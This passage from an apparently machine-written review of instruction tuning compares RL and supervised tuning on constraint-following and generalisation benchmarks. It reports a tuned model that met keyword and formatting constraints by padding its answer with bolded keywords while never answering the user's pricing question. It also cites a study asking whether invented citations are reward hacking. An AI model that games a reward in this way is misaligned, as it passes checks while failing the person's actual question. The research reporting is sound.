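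IFEval no longer separates the best models. *ComplexIF* (2026) describes frontier models as near perfect on it and proposes a harder test that combines several constraints across a conversation.

### Reinforcement learning helped most on familiar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues compared preference training with RL on the same prompts and constraints, starting from two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

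| Starting model | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, RL | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

RL scored higher in all four comparisons. Its lead was 9 to 10 points on the familiar constraints but only 1 to 3 on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests that generalisation is not its main advantage.

Their full RL recipe did much better on new constraints, reaching 44.6 on IFBench with the same 8-billion-parameter model. It used 29 additional kinds of training constraint, none of them in IFBench, and combined several in each prompt. Variety helped here much as it had for T5. *VerIF* (2025) found that RL on five broad types of constraint also improved most types in IFEval, including some absent from training. *LIFT* (2026) cites two studies in which rewards based on checklists written by experts improved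 scores on other instruction-following tests.

Pyatkin and colleagues also ran RL directly on base models, skipping both SFT and preference training.

| Model | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

In every case, the instruction-tuned models did better on familiar constraints, and the base models, which had skipped instruction tuning, did better on unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' advantage to written reasoning, but it could also mean that instruction tuning hinders generalisation. The base models used a template that encouraged them to reason first, with up to 10,240 tokens for the whole answer, five times the limit in the team's standard setup. Running the tuned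 models with the same template and limit would separate the two explanations.

The models trained from the base were also poor at nearly everything else. The Qwen model scored 15.3 on GSM8K, while the Tülu 3 model trained with the same kind of RL scored 83.2, and it almost never won a comparison on AlpacaEval. RL on constraints teaches a model to follow constraints, but a general assistant still needs broader training.

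The tuned models sometimes followed the constraints at the expense of answering the question. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer had to include certain keywords, meet a minimum length and highlight some sections. The model filled its answer with repeated keywords in bold and never mentioned a price. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for answers that people would prefer, the AlpacaEval score recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6 to 30.

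### Does supervised tuning memorise?

Chu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim about the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model to play a card game, combining the numbers on the cards to reach a target, and to navigate streets from images. They then changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards different values. RL training carried over to the changed rules and to new visual conditions, but SFT training did not, and the model seemed to keep applying the original rules.

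Huan and colleagues reported a similar pattern in maths later that year. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), they found that RL on maths problems also improved other abilities, while SFT on maths often harmed abilities unrelated to reasoning. The models trained with RL stayed closer to the base model. This makes sense because RL reinforces answers the model already produces, whereas SFT pushes it towards text from other sources.

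Chu and colleagues nevertheless found that they needed to run SFT before RL to make the model's output format stable enough for RL to work. This finding is compatible with the claim that tuning mostly teaches format.

The replies mostly dispute whether the comparison was fair:

- *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* argues that ordinary SFT generalises as well as RL, or better, when the training data is suitable.
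- *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) accepts that there is a gap and changes the loss, giving less weight to examples that the model predicts poorly.
- *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also accepts the gap, in models that take images as well as text, and tries to close it by filtering the SFT data.
- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used no long written reasoning in their SFT data and that Huan and colleagues trained only briefly. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is a different question from whether it gains new ones.

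Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In RL, a model may produce dozens of attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset often has one solution per problem. When SFT had as many correct solutions to learn from as RL did, it generalised much better than before. When they matched the total number of attempts, including the failed ones that only RL can use, SFT generalised as well as RL, and it did better than RL when they also mixed data sources carefully.

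This is good evidence that much of RL's reported advantage came from the amount and variety of data. It doesn't show that the two methods are interchangeable in practice, because supervised tuning needs a supply of correct solutions, which RL produces as part of training.

The dispute is also less relevant to instruction tuning than the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* suggests. Chu and colleagues tuned on particular games, and training on one set of rules does not teach a model that the rules can change. FLAN and T0, by contrast, relied on variety across dozens of tasks. The paper shows a problem with narrow supervised data, and the Tülu 3 result on constraints is a milder case of it. Neither result contradicts the gains that earlier teams measured on held-out tasks.

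### New problems, and how much they owe to tuning

The strongest models of late 2026 solve problems that were not in any tuning set. Some of these problems had no known solution when the models were trained, so developers could not have supplied the answers. Large instruction-tuned decoder-only models can therefore do new tasks, even if doubts remain about particular benchmarks.

Instruction tuning is not necessarily why large decoder-only models can do new tasks. They also have far more pretraining than FLAN had, a long RL stage and time to reason before they answer. To isolate the effect of any one factor, researchers would have to compare models with and without it, and almost nobody outside the labs that build the models can do that.

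*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether later training makes models invent more references, had to leave closed models out of its main tests because they have no public base version. Without one, the effect of training after pretraining can't be separated from other differences between models. The study instead used Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers published a checkpoint for every stage of training.

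Open weights don't always solve this problem. *Olmo 3* notes that Qwen3 32B, its closest competitor, has no released base model. Developers release tuning data even less often. When Lambert and colleagues checked in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, had released post-training data. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether a task is new to a model.

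The largest decoder whose training stages are public is therefore the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and its base model dates from 2024. Anyone can tune that base model again on different data, but this is expensive. Lambert and colleagues needed 256 GPUs and could try only a few training settings.

### Where direct comparison ends

The largest instruction-tuned encoder-decoders are much smaller. The largest dense one appears to be Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2023. The largest by total parameters is probably a mixture of experts that Shen and colleagues tuned, which has 259 billion but uses only a small part of them for each token.

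Controlled comparisons stop at even smaller model sizes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained matched pairs only up to 8 billion parameters. The largest encoder-decoder model converted from Gemma 2 is about twice that size, but it also has twice the parameters of its decoder-only counterpart. For larger models, the available comparisons pair models such as mT0 and BLOOMZ, which differ in size, data and pretraining.

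No one has published an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder comparable in size to dense decoders of 70 or 405 billion parameters. Researchers can still measure whether tuning helps decoders of those sizes, but any claim that an encoder-decoder would have gained more or less is an extrapolation from models at most a tenth as large.
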